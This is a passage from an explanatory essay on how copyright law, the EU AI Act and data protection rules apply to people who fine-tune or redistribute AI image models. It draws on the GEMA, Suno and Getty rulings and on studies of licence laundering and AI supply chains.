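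In TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz dislikes some of the court's wording but agrees that the models reproduce the lyrics. Courts have long treated compressed files and thumbnails as copies, and he sees no difference in principle between weights and bits on a hard drive.

OpenAI also relied on the text-and-data-mining exception. The court accepted that the exception covers copying works to compile training data, but not the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). A trainer could therefore lawfully download a photograph from a link in a dataset and still infringe copyright by training a model that memorises it.

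The court held OpenAI responsible because OpenAI had picked the data, trained the model and controlled what it memorised, The Decoder reports. A fine-tuner made none of those choices for the base model. But the court also ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*. By the same logic, a fine-tuner who puts a copy of a model that has memorised the lyrics on a German server makes a new copy of the lyrics.

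In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno, over six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original. The order in Munich Regional Court I (2026) forbids Suno to offer the model in Germany, or to offer an application that uses such a model. A similar order against others would cover people who upload weights and companies that build products on them, but nobody appears to have sought one against either group.

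The Suno court also ruled on training that took place in the United States. Only collecting societies can bring such a claim, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, so a photographer would need a body such as VG Bild-Kunst to sue.

Neither judgment is final. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected it to centre on whether memorised text is a copy. The Suno judgment was also still open to challenge when CMS summarised it.

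### Getty's photographs and a model trained abroad

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the photographs used to train Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying in Britain, and during the trial Getty admitted that it had no evidence that the training and development had happened there. It withdrew its claim about the training (Tobitt 2025), so the court never ruled on whether training on Getty's pictures without permission is lawful.

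Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies that somebody else made. British law forbids people to import or distribute an "article" if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were such an article, because anyone who had trained the model in Britain would have had to copy Getty's photographs. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not claim the weights stored the photographs.

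Judge Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so weights can qualify. But she held that an infringing copy has to be or contain a copy, and the weights had never contained a photograph. It was "not enough" that the trainer's computers held Getty's photographs while training the weights, she said in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. For now, importing a model into Britain is therefore lawful if its maker trained it abroad and it stores no copies, according to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, a sponsored article.

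Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, but no judgment seems to have appeared yet.

A win for Getty would affect people who pass on model weights more than it would affect Stability AI. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that only the downloadable version of the model enters the UK, since the web version runs on servers abroad. Stability AI could stop offering the file and keep its web service, but a British company that shares the file with customers would be distributing an infringing copy. Its liability would depend on what it knew, and after such a judgment it would struggle to claim that it didn't know the copy was infringing.

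Both readings have awkward consequences. Under Getty's, a model that an American company trained lawfully under fair use could be an infringing copy once it arrives in Britain, even if no picture could ever be recovered from it. Under Smith's, a company can train a model wherever the law is most lenient and then bring the model to Britain.

### How far the rulings conflict

The London and Munich courts both asked whether the weights contained the work, although The Decoder describes the rulings as opposites and The Freelance says that the Suno judgment directly contradicts the London one. GEMA demonstrated that the model reproduced the lyrics, while Getty did not argue that the weights contained its photographs. A photographer might therefore succeed in London by making a model reproduce a particular picture, and would probably fail in Munich without doing so.

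Few pictures from a large link dataset would meet the Munich test. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and other researchers chose 350,000 captions whose pictures were among the most duplicated in Stable Diffusion's training data. They generated 500 pictures for each caption and found about a hundred near-copies. Small fine-tuning sets are much more likely to leave copies because models memorise them easily, so the photographs most likely to be in a fine-tuned model's weights are the ones the fine-tuner chose.

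Even a fine-tuner who adds no protected pictures can be liable for the model's output. In both Munich cases the court held the company that ran the service responsible, not the user who typed the request. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that Szpunar thinks Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini. Someone who runs a picture service on a fine-tuned model is in a similar position, even if the copying originated in the base model.

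### The AI Act's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, so a fine-tuner needs to know whether changing somebody else's model makes them the provider of a new one. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as the test. If C is the number of calculations used in training, a modifier becomes a provider when

C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original model)

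The first public version of Stable Diffusion took at most 1.7 × 10²³ calculations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is about 5.7 × 10²². A fine-tuner with the same equipment would need about 50,000 processor-hours to reach it, a third of the original total. Eight processors, the number Clay Mullis borrowed to fine-tune GLIDE, would have to run for 260 days. Training the whole model cost an estimated $600,000, so the modification would cost about $200,000. A hobbyist who fine-tunes for a day on one processor reaches 0.05 percent of the threshold.

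A fine-tuner who can't find out how much computation it took to train the original model instead uses a third of the Act's general threshold, or 3.3 × 10²² floating-point operations. For models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵.

A fine-tuner who crosses the threshold has to cover only the modification and the data used for it in their documentation, copyright policy and public training summary. They don't become answerable for the original data. A company that fine-tuned a LAION-trained model on its own catalogue of umbrellas would describe the catalogue and leave the description of LAION to the original trainer.

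These rules generally do not cover people who only pass on weights. Under the guidelines, the provider of a model in a repository is the developer who uploaded it, not the company that runs the repository. However, if a model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there becomes the model's provider.

The test is easy to apply, but for many victims it measures the wrong thing. Mullis needed very modest equipment to undo much of OpenAI's safeguard. Someone can train a model in less than a day to imitate a woman's face from a handful of photographs, without taking on the AI Act's provider duties. The woman would have to rely on privacy law, criminal law or the platform's policy.

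### Using a model whose training broke data protection law

The GDPR has no computing threshold. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, dealt with AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. Much depends on whether the model is anonymous. The Board doesn't accept that weights are anonymous merely because they are numbers. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or of getting it by querying the model, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use.

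The Board then considered what happens if the original training was unlawful:

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and the company that trained it also uses it | Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the use unlawful |
| The model contains personal data, and another company uses it | The other company must make an appropriate assessment of whether the training was unlawful |
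| The model is anonymous, whoever uses it | The GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach doesn't carry over |

Most fine-tuners of a model that isn't anonymous are in the middle row. They should consider where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found the training unlawful. The Board expects more care where the risks to individuals are greater, but it doesn't ask the fine-tuner to repeat the trainer's work.

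A company that fine-tunes a model trained on LAION-5B can find plenty of information about the dataset. LAION-5B includes links to pictures of named children and a clinical photograph of the artist Lapine, so the training data probably included sensitive pictures, though this does not show that a particular model retains them. No regulator seems to have declared the training of Stable Diffusion unlawful, but a company that made no enquiry would still find it hard to show that it had made any assessment.

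Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, so unlawful training would not affect their use. Under the Board's opinion, a company can still reach that result, but it has to show that the result holds for the particular model.

Regulators can order a company to erase the training data or even the model. The GDPR also requires a company that erases personal data to tell everyone who received it, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that published weights for anonymous download usually has no list of recipients.

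### Licences that change along the way

A fine-tuner who wants to check a base model usually starts with the licence shown on its page. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a user can learn from that label. They traced datasets on Hugging Face to the models trained on them, and then to the applications on GitHub that use those models. They read the declared licence at each step and grouped the licences by the obligations they impose. After filtering, they had 232,270 chains, with 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

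In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no clear licence. The maker of an unlicensed item keeps all rights to it. In 91,067 chains, or 39 percent, an item with an unknown licence led to one with a definite licence further along, which Jewitt and colleagues call "unknown laundering". One popular language model, used by 1,656 applications, carries a permissive licence, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence. The top tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5 percent of the unknown laundering from dataset to model.

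Restrictions also disappear when the dataset's licence is clear. Among the 87,639 chains from dataset to application with a known licence at every step, 37.5 percent lost at least one category of obligation. Permissive terms survived in 95.1 percent of cases, but no category with real obligations survived in more than 7 percent. The terms of Wukong, a list of links to about 100 million pictures with Chinese captions, forbid commercial use and derivatives. None of 89 models built on it kept that restriction.

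A missing restriction doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. Whether a dataset's licence binds the makers of a model depends partly on whether the model contains anything from the dataset. Jewitt and colleagues also compared licence labels rather than full legal texts. Their study could include only the 7.1 percent of Hugging Face models that declare their training data, and nobody knows whether the others are better or worse at keeping restrictions.

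Tracing licence labels back to their source probably understates the problem for link datasets. A chain that starts with LAION-5B would look sound because the list's own licence is clear and permissive. A fine-tuner could trace every label correctly back to LAION and still learn nothing about the rights in the photographs.

### Mapping who supplies whom

The other way to check is to find out which organisations contributed to a model. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) began with 36 large model developers and searched Google for their deals and partnerships in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They collected more than 13,000 documents and used a language model to extract relationships from them. The resulting network covers about 9,700 organisations and people, or 4,520 organisations after stricter filtering, linked by 37,472 relationships.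 Of 50 extracted relationships they checked by hand, 45 were correct in every respect, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked.

Among companies, the best-connected tenth held about 80 percent of all relationship strength. For data relationships, the figure was 71 percent across 559 companies, the lowest of any relationship type measured. Because data relationships are less concentrated, a fine-tuner who can easily name the few big cloud and model companies would have to trace many more data suppliers. The figures are based on relationships found in public documents, not on how much data or money changed hands.

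The map has the least information about how link datasets are made and used. LAION is not among the 36 starting points, although Stability AI and Hugging Face are. About 80 percent of the relationships appear in only one document within a given month. The team also left individual people out of its analysis, so it wouldn't count a volunteer such as Mullis as an actor. Companies announce investments and partnerships, but hardly anyone announces that they have downloaded a link dataset.

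### The accountability horizon

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon" in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). It is the point in the chain beyond which an organisation can't see who is involved or what they are doing. A company normally knows its immediate suppliers and customers but has little information about anyone further away.

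A published list of links lets fine-tuners see further up the supply chain than usual. Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion can read its model card, find LAION's name and inspect the rows, but can't see what the trainer downloaded from those addresses. If a company keeps its sources secret, people who fine-tune its commercial model can't see past the company. Reed and colleagues add that even a willing supplier may not know about a risk, or the risk may appear only when somebody combines the supplier's work with something else. Thiel's point about models that combine what they learned about sex and about children is an example, since the danger isn't apparent from either kind of picture alone.

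Lack of information is only part of the explanation. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many were building one module among many, and thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were for the person before or after them to answer. The sample is small and can't show how common this attitude is, but it fits a chain of links, lists and weights well, because a list-maker can point to the source site, a trainer to the list and a fine-tuner to the trainer.

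### How much a fine-tuner should answer for

One reason to hold fine-tuners answerable for the original data is that they benefit from it and choose which model to start from. If using a model trained on badly sourced data carried a risk, they would look for well-documented models, and trainers would have a reason to supply them. Without that risk, a company could pay a research group to build the list of links and train a model, then fine-tune it for commercial use and disclaim responsibility for the earlier steps.

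Most fine-tuners can neither find nor fix problems in the base model's training data. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. A fine-tuner can stop offering their own version and filter the pictures they add, but they can't remove a photograph's influence from the base model. A hobbyist also can't afford to compensate people for the mistakes in a list of billions of rows. Full liability would mostly favour large companies that train their own models and can afford lawyers, and whose data is often harder to inspect.

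Limiting the duty to what the fine-tuner adds is therefore the better starting point, and it matches the AI Act's approach. But someone who removes a safeguard should answer for that, however little data or computing it took, because the change was theirs. Specific knowledge should also count. A person who uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 again after the Stanford report, knowing of the concern about abuse images, is in a different position from a student who downloaded it in 2022.

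Documentation takes little effort by comparison. A fine-tuner can name the exact base model and the pictures they added, and repeat any known warnings and restrictions. Hugging Face's model pages already have a field for training datasets, but few uploaders fill it in. Jewitt and colleagues want the platform to show the licences of a model's datasets beside the model's own and to warn when they conflict. Hugging Face could also warn about known problems with the data. For example, a model whose page names the original LAION-5B would carry a notice that LAION had withdrawn that list. It would then be harder for uploaders to blame the trainer for not telling them.
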